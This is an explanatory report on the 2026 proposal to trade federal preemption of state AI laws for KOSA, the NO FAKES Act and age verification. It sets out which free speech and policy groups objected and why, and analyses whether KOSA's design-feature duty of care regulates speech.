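# Free speech groups' objections to trading state AI preemption for federal online safety laws

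## What the White House and Senator Blackburn were negotiating

In June 2026 the White House and Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, were negotiating a package of federal legislation on artificial intelligence (AI) and online safety. Axios reported on 8 June, in *White House, Hill relaunch effort to block state AI laws*, that the White House would support the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), the NO FAKES Act and age verification requirements in exchange for Congress preempting some state AI laws. Preemption means that federal law overrides state law. Free speech, civil liberties and free-market groups soon objected, some only to the bills and others to the exchange as well.

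KOSA would put a duty of care on online platforms, requiring them to use reasonable care in their design features to prevent listed harms to minors, including anxiety, depression and eating disorders. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, would enforce much of the bill. The NO FAKES Act would create a federal right in a person's voice and likeness. It mainly targets digital replicas, which are highly realistic, computer-generated versions of an identifiable person's voice or likeness. Platforms would have to remove unauthorised replicas once notified. Age verification means proving a user's age from a document or record tied to that user's identity.

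Blackburn's office did not say which bill would supply the age verification. Other accounts soon pointed to the App Store Accountability Act, sponsored by Senator Mike Lee of Utah, which would make app stores verify every user's age and obtain a parent's consent before a minor downloads an app. On 10 June the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that favours preemption, listed the bill with KOSA and the NO FAKES Act in *Congress Should Divide and Conquer on AI, Deepfakes, and Children's Safety* (2026). Mitchell (2026) reported in *Republicans Face Last Chance Before Midterms to Protect Kids From Online Threats* that two sources gave the same list to the Daily Signal, a conservative news site, a week later. Lee's bill is probably the right one, but the evidence for this comes from unnamed sources.

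The fullest account of the talks is Politico's *White House's new push to block state AI laws* (2026). On Monday 8 June, the day of the Axios report, senior officials met four groups that campaign on children's safety or sexual abuse. They asked whether the groups would support a package built on KOSA and the App Store Accountability Act, along with preemption of some state laws on children's online safety. Jon Schweppe of the American Principles Project, a conservative group, attended and said officials had described this as a baseline for negotiation. He also said the White House had wanted preemption from the start and believed a strong children's safety package was the way to reach the 60 votes most bills need to overcome a Senate filibuster.

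Officials held separate meetings with technology companies that day. Politico cites one account that Apple, Meta, Google and xAI attended. All four had shown interest in a single set of federal rules, but they disagreed about what to accept in exchange. Apple and Google opposed the App Store Accountability Act, which would make them responsible for checking ages, while Meta had lobbied hard for it. Mitchell writes that Meta reportedly dropped its opposition to the package because of the preemption clause and the app store bill. One advocate who had worked on KOSA took this as a sign that a version Meta could accept might not be worth having.

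Nobody outside the talks had seen a text, and the most important unknown was the scope of preemption. Blackburn's spokesperson told reporters that the package was not "blanket preemption of all laws regulating AI or child safety" and would only stop states from legislating on the subjects it covered. Her office called this subject-matter preemption. But Politico reported that it was still unresolved whether the White House would seek to block a wide range of state AI rules or only state action on narrow issues such as checking the ages of social media users.

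According to Mitchell's sources, the proposal officials presented to advocates on 8 June was broader than the spokesperson's description suggests. It had five points: one on KOSA, two on preempting state AI laws, and two on app stores and app developers. The preemption points covered state laws that conflicted with KOSA or the App Store Accountability Act. They also covered state children's safety laws more widely, including all state social media protections, such as age verification and parental consent, and state versions of the GUARD Act, a bill to restrict minors' use of AI chatbots. Many of those social media laws have little to do with AI, so if the sources were right, "preemption of state AI laws" was an imprecise description of the proposal.

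The White House did not publicly commit to any of this. An official told Politico that the meetings were "pre-decisional" and that the administration had no position on the proposals discussed. But Biometric Update's *White House, Senate revive push to block state AI laws* cites reports that the offices represented at the meeting had expressed support for the two children's bills. By 24 June, Blackburn said the White House had "signaled its support for the duty of care", according to Axios' *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated* (2026). Factions inside the White House still disagreed over how broadly any deal should preempt state law. That week, the House Energy and Commerce Committee published its own children's safety package, the KIDS Act, which included a version of KOSA without the duty of care.

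The contents were still open to additions. The children's safety groups pressed for the GUARD Act, and some made it a condition of their support. Some conservatives also wanted a bill requiring age verification on pornography sites. Turner Loesel of the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, wrote on 17 June that the public still did not know the substantive details, especially the reach of preemption. But Loesel's *A Pyrrhic Bargain on AI Preemption* (2026) urged the administration to walk away. He could do so because KOSA, the NO FAKES Act and the App Store Accountability Act were published bills whose clauses a critic could quote. Arguments about the preemption half had to rely on a spokesperson's summary and on leaks, so they deserve less confidence.

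### The three-year freeze

Axios reported that a separate House draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would block state AI regulation for three years and formally establish a Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Next Web's *White House offers to trade state AI preemption*, which credited Axios for the story, mistakenly attributed both provisions to Blackburn's package. The mix-up may have happened because the Axios article describes the House draft a few lines below its account of Blackburn's talks.

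Obernolte and Trahan had released their draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, on 4 June. The 269-page draft deals mainly with the safety of advanced models and effects on workers. Its preemption clause covers state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model and expires after three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The clause would leave in place state laws on the use or deployment of AI, but it would block, for example, a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, because that law concerns how companies build models.

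Anyone relying on the mistaken account would overestimate how much power the states stood to lose at first and might underestimate how long they would lose it. The preemption Blackburn's office described would cover only the subjects in the package, which is much narrower than a freeze on all state AI regulation. The mistaken account also gives a three-year limit, but Axios, Politico and the Daily Signal reported no end date for Blackburn's version.

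### Earlier attempts at preemption

The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July 2025 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. In December 2025, after at least one more attempt had failed in Congress, President Donald Trump signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The order created a task force to sue states over their AI laws, threatened to withhold some of their federal broadband money, and called for a preemption bill that would leave lawful state protections for children in place. On 20 March 2026, the White House released its *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which recommended that Congress preempt state AI laws that "impose undue burdens".

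Blackburn had done more than anyone to defeat the first of these attempts. In the last days before the 2025 vote, she and Senator Ted Cruz of Texas agreed to a compromise five-year pause that would exempt state laws protecting children and performers. She then withdrew from the deal and joined the Democratic senator Maria Cantwell in an amendment to strike the whole provision. *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025) quotes her telling the Senate that the states were the ones "protecting children in the virtual space".

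Her objection was conditional, though. She said Congress could not block the states from protecting their citizens until it passed preemptive federal laws "like the Kids Online Safety Act and an online privacy framework," according to MeriTalk's *Senate Overwhelmingly Strikes AI Regulation Moratorium From Bill*. The June 2026 offer met the first half of that condition, but none of the reported versions of the package included a general online privacy law.

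Blackburn had also drafted her own bargain, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, which she circulated in March 2026. It already contained KOSA, the NO FAKES Act and the GUARD Act, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*. On children's safety, it would have preempted state laws only where they directly conflicted with it, and states could still have given minors more protection, according to the law firm Steptoe's *White House Releases National AI Policy Framework*. The five points that advocates heard in June went well beyond that. Zweifel-Keegan notes in *The plan to trade kids' safety rules for AI preemption* that Blackburn had another reason to want a deal, because she was running for the Republican nomination for governor of Tennessee and a legislative victory would help her campaign.

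The White House had to reconcile the package with its own earlier position. In its March framework, it favoured some form of age assurance (ways of establishing a user's age), but only for AI services that minors were likely to use, and it gave a parent's word as an example of an acceptable method. It suggested that Congress consider a federal right against unauthorised digital replicas, with "clear exceptions for parody, satire, news reporting" and other protected works. It also warned Congress against "ambiguous standards about permissible content, or open-ended liability", which is much the same complaint that the free speech groups would make about KOSA. Kraus (2026) points out in *White House AI Framework Proposes Industry-Friendly Legislation* that the warning is broad enough for opponents to use against many different child safety proposals. Still, it is hard to reconcile with support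 for a broad duty of care unless the drafters of the final text were to narrow that duty considerably.

### The constitutional tests

Most of the objections to the bills are based on the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids the government from abridging the freedom of speech. It does not restrict private companies, so a platform may delete a post because its owners dislike it, but a statute that pushes the platform to delete the post raises a First Amendment question.

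The First Amendment protects nearly everything people say, write or publish, including what is offensive or wrong. It protects a lawn sign calling the mayor a fool, for example, but not a car seller's lie about the mileage, which is fraud. Fraud, obscenity and defamation are among the few categories of speech that government may restrict because of what they communicate. The protection extends to reading and listening, and minors have it as well as adults. Platforms can also claim it. The Congressional Research Service's *First Amendment Challenges to Regulation of Social Media* (2026) cites *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court held that a platform's choices about which views to carry are expression.

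A law is content-based if it applies to speech because of its topic or message. A town's ban on loudspeakers in residential streets after 10 p.m. is content-neutral, because it treats a campaign speech and a dance track alike. If the town banned only loudspeakers that broadcast campaign speeches, the rule would be content-based.

It is harder to tell whether a law is content-based when it regulates online platforms, and courts have disagreed. Virginia limited the time minors could spend on social media without a parent's consent, but exempted services devoted mainly to news, sports, entertainment or shopping. A trial court held that the law was content-based because these exemptions sorted speech by subject. Florida's law defined the platforms it covered by what users could do on them. In 2025 a federal appeals court found that law likely to be content-neutral because the definition referred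 to "a form of expression, not a subject matter".

Whether a law is content-based usually determines how strictly a court reviews it. Courts presume that content-based laws are unconstitutional and apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that the law serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. Few laws survive this test. For example, a town might ban strike leaflets outside a school to keep children safe from crowds on the pavement. Children's safety is a compelling interest, but the ban would fail because the town could forbid people to block the pavement instead.

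Content-neutral laws that burden speech generally face intermediate scrutiny, which means they must serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech, without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. The ten o'clock rule on loudspeakers would probably pass, because people need sleep and a campaigner can still use a loudspeaker all afternoon. A round-the-clock ban probably wouldn't, because it would also stop a lot of speech that doesn't keep anyone awake. The government does not have to prove that it chose the least restrictive rule, so supporters of an online safety law usually try to show that it regulates something other than content.

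Vagueness is a separate defect, and it violates the constitutional guarantee of due process. A law is too vague if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids, or if its wording lets officials decide case by case whom to punish. For example, if a park banned "unsuitable conversation", two friends discussing a divorce on a bench could not know whether they were breaking the rule, and a warden could choose to enforce it only against people whose politics he disliked. Courts are stricter about vagueness when a law affects speech.

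A chilling effect occurs when people give up lawful speech for fear of punishment. For example, a town introduces a fine for displaying anything that might distress a child, and a café owner there has a poster on her noticeboard from a support group for people with eating disorders. The poster is very likely lawful, but she gains nothing by keeping it and risks a fine, so she takes it down without any official telling her to. The effect is strongest when the person deciding is carrying someone else's words, as the café owner is and as platforms are with almost everything their users post.

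Because of this danger, courts make it easier to challenge an entire law in speech cases. A challenger who wants a court to strike down a whole law must usually show that it is invalid in every application. In speech cases, the challenger need only show that a substantial number of the law's applications are unconstitutional, judged against its legitimate ones. The Congressional Research Service traces this exception, the overbreadth doctrine, to the deterrent effect that broadly written laws can have on expression. Challengers still need a good deal of evidence. In *Moody*, the Supreme Court declined to decide whether the Florida and Texas laws on content moderation were invalid as a whole, because nobody had yet worked out which services and functions those laws covered.

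## Who objected in June 2026 and what they said

The Axios report of 8 June quoted no objectors. Over the next ten days at least six organisations criticised the package or the bills in it: the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), ITIF, R Street, the James Madison Institute, the Taxpayers Protection Alliance and Fight for the Future. The Next Web summed up the early reaction as "Free speech groups object" but quoted only one such group, FIRE. Of the six, only FIRE and Fight for the Future work mainly on speech or digital rights. The other four are free-market or technology policy organisations, and at least three of them wanted Congress to preempt state AI laws.

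The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Center for Democracy and Technology are more obviously civil liberties groups. They also made statements in June, but about other proposals or one bill on its own.

### Statements about the package

FIRE is a free speech group that began by defending students and academics and now takes First Amendment cases of all kinds. Futurism, a technology news site, quoted FIRE's warning that "taken together, these bills would fundamentally change the internet as we know it". The Next Web ran the same line on 10 June. The quotation is known only from press reports, so its original date and context are uncertain.

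The two articles probably should not count as separate confirmation. Both describe FIRE as Koch-funded and use the same 71% figure in a confusing sentence about Instagram users, which suggests that one drew on the other or that they shared a source. Futurism also repeatedly misnames KOSA as "KORA", and The Next Web confuses the package with the Obernolte-Trahan draft. Still, the quotation fits FIRE's established position. In December 2024, FIRE published *Four big reasons you should oppose KOSA*, which objected to the duty of care and predicted that the bill would push platforms to verify ages and so end anonymous speech.

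FIRE's statement refers to "these bills", and neither article reports its view on blocking state AI laws. The statement is good evidence that FIRE opposed the bills the White House was offering to support, but it doesn't show whether FIRE would have welcomed preemption without them.

The articles also describe FIRE differently from how it describes itself. Futurism says that conservative private interests such as the billionaire Charles Koch fund it, and The Next Web shortens this to "Koch-funded conservative organisation". FIRE calls itself nonpartisan. A donor's politics are weak evidence of a group's own, and in its 2024 article on KOSA, FIRE raises concerns about officials of both parties. It says a conservative FTC could restrict information about gender transition clinics, and a liberal one could restrict information about crisis pregnancy centres, which counsel women against abortion.

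ITIF responded on 10 June with a statement from Ash Johnson, a senior policy manager. Johnson supported the White House on preemption and said Congress had made a mistake in 2025 by dropping the ten-year moratorium. But Johnson wanted Congress to pass preemption separately and keep working on the children's safety and digital replica bills, because all of those bills contained flaws "that would hinder innovation". The statement objects to the package but makes no First Amendment argument, so it is not a free speech objection.

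R Street, a free-market think tank in Washington, published an undated response by 11 June. It called the trade "a bad deal" and urged technology companies, policymakers and the public to reject it. It considered all three bills unconstitutional and expected long court fights over each. It also said that "some degree of state AI preemption is still needed", but thought the White House was conceding too much for a package that might deliver little of it. It feared "Swiss cheese" preemption, which would leave existing state rules standing, allow many more, and add new federal rules on top.

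R Street's commentary describes the version of KOSA that the Senate passed in 2024, but the package was to use the current Senate bill, which slightly weakens the commentary. Both versions have a duty of care, so R Street's main objection still applies, but the phrases it quotes from the earlier text may not appear in the later one.

The James Madison Institute published Loesel's article on 17 June. Like R Street, the institute favours relief from state AI laws. Loesel called both that relief and children's online safety "incredibly important goals". He thought their importance was a reason to keep them apart, and said that any bill that could stand on its merits should go forward independently. He also objected to the proposed addition of the GUARD Act. Both he and R Street preferred to rely on parental controls that companies such as Apple, Google, Meta and OpenAI already offered.

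The Taxpayers Protection Alliance, which campaigns for lower taxes and smaller government, commented on the package twice in two days. On 17 June it led a coalition of policy organisations in a letter to the Senate Commerce Committee. According to the group's announcement, *Coalition Warns KOSA and ASAA Would Endanger Privacy and Enable Censorship* (2026), the coalition opposed tying a federal AI proposal to KOSA and the App Store Accountability Act. The announcement does not mention the NO FAKES Act. The coalition also raised the risk that hackers would obtain the personal data collected for age checks, according to a passage from the letter in The Nexus of Privacy's *KOSA, the KIDS Act, AI, Bad Internet Bills*, a blog post by an opponent of these bills.

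On 18 June the alliance's research director, David McGarry, followed with an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, *A last-ditch effort to enact online censorship* (2026). McGarry argued that Blackburn was combining KOSA with preemption to win votes from legislators who might never support KOSA alone. Writing largely for Republicans, he warned that a future Democratic administration would inherit any power over speech they created. McGarry did not say whether the alliance wanted state AI laws preempted, and neither did the coalition in its announcement. A free-market group might well want that, but opposing a link between two proposals doesn't show whether a group supports either one.

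Fight for the Future, a digital rights campaign group, objected to the package from the left. Its director, Evan Greer, responded in the group's *Statement* on 17 June to news that Meta had dropped its opposition to KOSA. Greer said that Microsoft, Apple, X, Snap and Pinterest already supported the bill, and that large companies liked it because it left their business model alone. Greer said Meta had changed sides to get what it really wanted, "AI preemption". Greer also feared that the Trump administration's FTC would use KOSA against LGBTQ people, while McGarry feared how Democrats would use it.

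The statement is hostile to the trade, but Greer never explicitly says that Congress should leave state AI laws alone. Fight for the Future probably does not favour preemption, since it described it as a prize for Meta. The group's opposition to KOSA is explicit and continued after June. On 5 August, Fight for the Future (2026) criticised the Senate Commerce Committee for approving the Senate version that day. It also welcomed the committee's failure to advance the SCREEN Act, which would require pornography sites to verify users' ages.

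### Statements about other bills

Much of what digital rights groups said in late June was about the KIDS Act, which the House passed on 29 June by 267 votes to 117, under a fast-track procedure that requires a two-thirds majority. The bill includes provisions from 14 earlier proposals, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *House Advances Bipartisan Kids' Online Safety Bill, But Senate Showdown Looms* (2026). One of these proposals is called the Kids Online Safety Act, as is Blackburn's bill, so complaints about the House bill are easily mistaken for complaints about hers. The KIDS Act does not preempt state AI laws, according to Politico's *Kids’ safety package wins House approval* (2026). A group could therefore oppose it without having any view on the trade.

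The shared name also worried Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat who sponsors the Senate version with Blackburn. He warned that technology lobbyists might exploit confusion between the two bills. He and Senator Maria Cantwell urged the House to reject its own version.

Some of the package's critics wrote separately about the KIDS Act. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance opposed it on 23 June, and in *TPA to Congress* (2026) the group's president, David Williams, called it "a pathetic parade of heavy-handed bills". R Street's *The KIDS Act Is Not All Right*, published after the House vote, was a little less harsh and accepted that some of the proposals would be praiseworthy on their own. FIRE also published an analysis of the KIDS Act and the SCREEN Act, according to a summary on Hacker News, a technology forum. These objections to federal control over how platforms work are consistent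 with what the same groups said about the package, but they are not statements about the package itself.

EFF is a digital rights organisation that combines lawsuits with campaigning. On 9 June, Trendacosta (2026), in *Tell Congress*, asked readers to oppose the NO FAKES Act. The appeal was prompted by a planned vote in the Senate Judiciary Committee rather than by the package, although it appeared the day after the Axios report. Later that month, EFF's *The KIDS Act Would Require Age Checks To Get Online* (2026) argued that the House bill would lead many companies to restrict access by age to protect themselves from legal risk. On 3 August, Mullin (2026), in *The Senate Should Reject KOSA's Privacy Risks*, opposed Blackburn's version of KOSA directly.

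In these articles, EFF opposed two of the bills in the package. The articles also give some idea of what it would have thought about combining them. In June, EFF complained that House leaders were moving many proposals at once instead of debating each on its merits, and in August it said it appreciated the Senate committee's decision to consider its bills separately. But none of this concerns preemption of state AI laws, so it isn't evidence that EFF rejected the White House's offer.

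The ACLU opposed preemption on 4 June, before Blackburn's package was public, in response to the Obernolte-Trahan draft released that day. Jina John, its senior policy counsel for AI, privacy and technology, said states "must be able to protect their own residents from harm" and pointed out that officials from both parties had fought earlier attempts to block them. John did not make this defence of state regulation depend on what Congress might offer in return, so it very likely applies to Blackburn's package as well, at least where the package would displace state AI protections.

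On children's safety, Jenna Leventoff, another senior policy counsel at the ACLU, told Roll Call in June that the House version of KOSA could lead platforms to take down "a lot less information" than the Senate version. She still thought officials might enforce its vague wording much like the Senate's duty of care, according to The Nexus of Privacy's quotation of the interview. The ACLU had earlier tried to narrow the bill in its *Letter for the record House EC KOSA Markup June 2024* (2024), which asked a House committee to remove personalised recommendations from the definition of "design feature" and concentrate on features such as autoplay. That leaves room for a version of KOSA with fewer speech problems, whereas FIRE and McGarry treated the duty of care as impossible to fix.

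The Center for Democracy and Technology, a non-profit that works on technology policy and civil liberties, issued a statement on the KIDS Act in June. Politico quoted Kate Ruane, the director of its Free Expression Project, on 29 June as saying that users of all ages deserved privacy protections, "not mandates to hand over more and more personal details". The centre had also joined a court brief against a Texas law that closely resembles the App Store Accountability Act, as The Nexus of Privacy notes. It would probably have objected to the age checks in Blackburn's package for the same reasons, but neither the statement nor the brief deals with trading state AI preemption for federal online safety laws.

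A much larger protest, on 18 June, targeted the Obernolte-Trahan bill rather than Blackburn's package. The campaign group Demand Progress and more than 130 other organisations, including the consumer group Public Citizen and the service workers' union SEIU, wrote to congressional leaders opposing the bill. According to Radio Free's *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* (2026), they objected that it would freeze state work on AI for three years. Readers who have seen that three-year term wrongly attached to Blackburn's package could easily mistake these groups for critics of the package. The groups were defending state AI laws, partly because chatbots had harmed children, and the announcement does not mention KOSA, the NO FAKES Act or age verification.

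### Positions on preemption and the bills

The positions in the table come from each organisation's own statements or from press quotations of them. "Unknown" means that none of the statements described above shows the organisation's position. The last column covers KOSA, the NO FAKES Act and age verification, including the App Store Accountability Act.

| Organisation | Does it want state AI laws preempted? | Does it accept the online safety bills? |
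|---|---|---|
| FIRE | Unknown | No |
| R Street | Yes, to some degree | No |
| James Madison Institute | Yes | No |
| Taxpayers Protection Alliance | Unknown | No to KOSA and the App Store Accountability Act; unknown on NO FAKES |
| ITIF | Yes | Not as written |
| Fight for the Future | Probably not | No to KOSA and broad age verification; unknown on NO FAKES |
| EFF | Unknown | No to KOSA, NO FAKES and age checks |
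| ACLU | No | Objects to KOSA's wording; unknown on the others |
| Center for Democracy and Technology | Unknown | Opposes age verification mandates; unknown on KOSA's duty of care and NO FAKES |

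## Whether a duty of care over design features regulates speech

KOSA's sponsors describe the duty of care as a product safety rule for the features that keep children on a platform. Critics think platforms could comply only by controlling what people post and read. Each description fits some parts of the bill. The difference matters in court because judges presume that a law restricting speech because of its content is unconstitutional, while a law about autoplay has a much better chance of being upheld.

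### The text of the duty

The Senate Commerce Committee approved the bill on 5 August 2026 with amendments by Blackburn, according to its *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*. The approved version covers social media, online video games, messaging applications and video streaming services that minors (people under 17) use or are reasonably likely to use, as the Congressional Research Service's *Kids Online Safety Act* (2026) explains.

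A covered platform must "exercise reasonable care in the creation and implementation of any design feature" in order to prevent or reduce seven kinds of harm to minors:

- eating disorders, substance use disorders and suicidal behaviour
- depressive and anxiety disorders, if they have objectively verifiable, diagnosable symptoms and are related to compulsive usage
- patterns of use that indicate compulsive usage
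- physical violence, and online harassment serious enough to affect a major life activity
- sexual exploitation and abuse
- the distribution, sale or use of narcotics, tobacco, cannabis, gambling or alcohol
- financial harm from unfair or deceptive practices

The duty applies only if a reasonable and prudent person would agree that the platform could have foreseen the harm and that the design feature contributed to it.

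The U.S. Senate's *Kids Online Safety Act* (2025), as Blackburn introduced it in May 2025, has the same duty and also defines its terms, though the August amendments may have changed some of the definitions. A design feature is any component that encourages minors to use the platform more often, for longer or more actively. The bill's examples include infinite scrolling, autoplay, notifications, rewards for time spent, filters that alter a person's appearance, and recommendation systems that use personal data. Compulsive usage means persistent, repetitive use that significantly affects a major life activity such as sleeping, eating or learning. The bill exempts non-profit organisations, schools, libraries and email services, along with news and sports sites that are not also social platforms.

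Two clauses in the introduced bill protect certain speech. The first limits the duty so that a platform need not stop minors from "deliberately and independently searching for" content, or from reaching information about preventing or mitigating the listed harms. The second bars government bodies from enforcing the duty based on the viewpoint users express in protected speech.

Senators had already narrowed the duty more than once. The American Action Forum's *KOSA Updates Seek To Address Critics' Concerns* explains that an earlier rewrite confined it to design features. The Congressional Research Service's *Kids Online Safety Act* (2024) shows that the bill the Senate passed on 30 July 2024 covered much the same services as the current one. But the 2024 bill listed anxiety and depression without linking them to compulsive usage, and it lacked the foreseeability test and the viewpoint clause.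 It also referred to the "promotion and marketing" of drugs and alcohol, which is speech, whereas the current bill refers to their distribution, sale or use. R Street's June commentary criticised this broader text.

These changes did not satisfy the bill's opponents. Senator Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, blocked a quick vote on 30 September 2026, arguing that the duty would "inevitably lead" to the stifling of protected speech (Ibrahim, *Rand Paul Was Right To Block the Senate's Attempt*, 2026). Paul was reusing a speech from July 2024, which opened with almost the same sentences, including the warning about a Pandora's box (Congressional Record, *Eliminate Useless Reports Act of 2024*, 2024). He may think the new limits make no difference, but the speech predates them and contains no argument for that view.

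### The objection, premise by premise

EFF and the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, both set out the objection at length in August 2026. Their reasoning comes to roughly this:

1. Some of the listed harms, such as eating disorders, arise through what a minor reads or watches.
2. A platform cannot tell in advance which lawful posts will contribute to such a harm.
3. A platform that faces liability for the harm, and loses little by hiding a lawful post, will find it cheapest to remove the material or keep minors away from it.
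4. The duty therefore suppresses lawful speech, even though its wording refers only to design.

Some critics overstate how little platform design contributes to harm. Commenting on a draft from late 2024, EFF wrote that harms such as eating disorders and suicidal behaviour "are not caused by the design of a platform". But the bill requires only that a feature contribute to a harm, and it is easy to see how one could. Suppose a girl looks at two dieting videos and the platform then recommends two hundred more. The recommendation system has plainly changed what she is exposed to. Its effect still depends on what the videos are about, since two hundred videos about trains would be very unlikely to contribute to an eating disorder.

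The critics' argument is weaker for anxiety and depression than they usually acknowledge. The Cato Institute argues that political, religious or climate content, or even a farming game, could contribute to a child's anxiety or depression. But the current text requires the child to have a diagnosable disorder related to compulsive usage, so a teenager upset by a news report would not qualify. The text sets no such condition for eating disorders, substance use disorders or suicidal behaviour, so these are much better examples for the critics.

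Harassment is another example, because online harassment consists largely of speech. The bill covers harassment "so severe, pervasive, or objectively offensive" that it affects a major life activity. The Supreme Court used nearly the same phrase about harassment between pupils in *Davis v. Monroe County Board of Education* (1999), but with "and" in place of "or", so the conduct had to be all three. Under KOSA's wording, a single offensive remark might be enough if it affected a child badly. The Cato Institute adds that people disagree along political lines about what harassment is, citing the misgendering of transgender people and anti-Christian speech.

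Supporters can answer the point about prediction with the foreseeability test, under which a platform is not responsible for harm that no reasonable person would have expected. But the test protects large platforms less than it seems to. A company with ten million teenage users can be almost certain that some of them will develop an eating disorder this year, and that some of those will have seen dieting videos in its feed. It can foresee the harm without knowing which teenagers are at risk or which videos might harm them.

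The argument then depends on how a cautious company would respond. EFF expects platforms to remove lawful posts or close whole forums on the listed topics. Cato Institute calls the problem a moderator's dilemma, because platforms are liable for moderating too little but face no penalty for silencing people by moderating too much. This account of the incentive is sound, but reasonable care is a limited obligation. A platform would not break the law merely because a child using it was harmed, and it could defend itself by showing that it had taken sensible precautions.

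Nobody can yet measure how far platforms would overreact, because no federal duty of this kind has been in force. The Cato Institute says platforms in Britain blocked discussions of the wars in Ukraine and Gaza after the Online Safety Act took effect, which is some evidence that companies err towards blocking. But the British act expressly requires services to keep children away from certain categories of content, and KOSA does not, so KOSA would probably lead to less blocking.

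### Four features under the duty

Autoplay is a design feature that can be cleanly separated from content. If a 13-year-old watches videos until two in the morning because each one starts by itself, the listed harm is compulsive usage, and the platform can address it by switching autoplay off for minors. The platform does not need to know whether the videos are about football or self-harm, and the child can still watch any of them by tapping the screen.

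A notification is itself a message, so a rule about late-night notifications comes closer to regulating speech. But a rule could require platforms to hold every alert to a minor from 11 p.m. until 7 a.m. and then deliver them all. It would treat a friend's joke and a news bulletin alike, as a 10 p.m. limit on loudspeakers does. A court might still object to a badly drafted version. In December 2024, a federal trial judge blocked California's limits on night-time and school-hours notifications, partly because they applied to some companies' alerts but not to similar alerts from others.

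The duty of care adds relatively little in these two cases. A separate section of the U.S. Senate bill as introduced already requires platforms to limit autoplay, infinite scrolling and notifications by default for any user they know to be a minor. The duty goes further mainly because it applies even when a platform does not know a particular user's age. The bill would therefore still largely cover supporters' clearest examples of design regulation if Congress deleted only the duty.

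A recommendation feed that ranks videos by how long similar users watch them might lead a 14-year-old from a few workout videos to videos about extreme dieting. The platform could respond without considering subject matter by no longer ranking by watch time, showing posts in date order, or limiting how many videos on any one topic appear in a row. It could also train software to find dieting videos and show fewer of them to minors, but that would be a decision about content.

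The wording of the duty lets a platform either shorten its feed or look for dieting videos, but listing eating disorders as a harm pushes platforms towards the second. If a regulator wanted to prove that a feed contributed to an eating disorder, the obvious evidence would be the videos it supplied. A platform that had only shortened its feed would then have to explain why it had not looked for dieting videos. The Congressional Research Service notes that courts can apply strict scrutiny when officials apply a law based on the content of speech, even if the law's text does not single out any content. An enforcement action over dieting videos could well fit that description.

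On an eating-disorder recovery forum, members describe relapses, discuss their weight and advise each other on treatment. Their posts are not design features, and the bill's clause on deliberate searches covers a minor who searches for the forum. The clause on information about preventing harm also helps the forum. If a charity runs the forum on its own site, the duty does not apply, because the bill exempts non-profit organisations.

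The risk is greater for a forum on a commercial platform. Recommending the forum to a teenager or sending an alert about a new reply would involve a design feature. The platform might stop doing both, and a teenager who doesn't know such forums exist would never find one. The two protective clauses limit only what the duty can require, so they don't prevent a cautious company from voluntarily hiding or closing the forum, which is the outcome EFF predicts.

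The viewpoint clause does not solve this problem either, because viewpoint is narrower than content. A platform that hid every discussion of purging would treat people who encourage it and people recovering from it alike, so it would not discriminate by viewpoint. But the rule would still single out a subject, and courts also apply strict scrutiny to government restrictions based on subject. EFF dismissed the clause in May 2025 as a "smokescreen". That is too harsh, since the clause would give a platform a defence against an official who targeted only one side of an argument.

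Another clause in the introduced bill helps the critics more directly. It preserves platforms' freedom to block "unlawful, obscene, or other harmful material to minors as described in section 102(a)". Section 102(a) is the duty of care, which is supposed to concern features and harms. The clause's drafters apparently thought of the listed harms at least partly as kinds of material. The clause permits blocking but doesn't require it, though a challenger would certainly quote it.

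### The supporters' reply

Supporters say the bill holds companies responsible for how they build their products. *Congress Has a Chance to Get Kids' Online Safety Right* (2026), by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that supports the bill, attributes many online harms to product design. *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online* (Liu, 2026) reports that Senator Maria Cantwell told the August committee meeting about young people who had died of fentanyl poisoning after buying pills from dealers on Snapchat. This is a strong example for the supporters because the First Amendment does not protect offers to sell illegal drugs, and a platform could make it harder for strangers to contact children without restricting lawful discussion of drugs.

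Two jury verdicts in March 2026 strengthened the reply. In New Mexico, a jury found that Meta had violated the state's consumer protection law in a case about child safety on its platforms. In Los Angeles, a jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a suit by a young woman who said the design of their services had addicted her as a child. Hers was one of the coordinated suits alleging that the companies designed their services to hook young users, which Roll Call's *Kids online safety push faces First Amendment hurdles* (2026) mentions. The judge told the jurors in her case not to hold the companies responsible for the content of the posts the plaintiff had seen.

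The Los Angeles verdict is good evidence against the claim that design cannot cause such harms, and it suggests that a court can ask jurors to separate design from content. It is weaker evidence about KOSA, because the jury looked back at one person's history with particular products, while KOSA would make every covered platform guess in advance which features might contribute to any of seven harms. The jurors also did not have to decide whether a statute like KOSA is constitutional. The New Mexico verdict is even weaker evidence on that question, because the case also concerned what Meta had told the public about safety, and the First Amendment does not protect a company that deceives its customers.

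The Cato Institute answers the supporters by imagining children who scroll endlessly through posts about gardening, healthy eating and classical music. It argues that nobody would then be drafting bills about design, and concludes that the real complaint is about content. This is wrong about KOSA's scope, because a child who lost sleep every night over gardening videos would fit the bill's definition of compulsive usage. It is more plausible as a guess about why senators support the bill. Cato quotes Senator Shelley Moore Capito, a West Virginia Republican, as saying that the legislation would help "filter out violent, sexual, and deceptive content". Cantwell also spoke of design choices that can expose children to harmful material.

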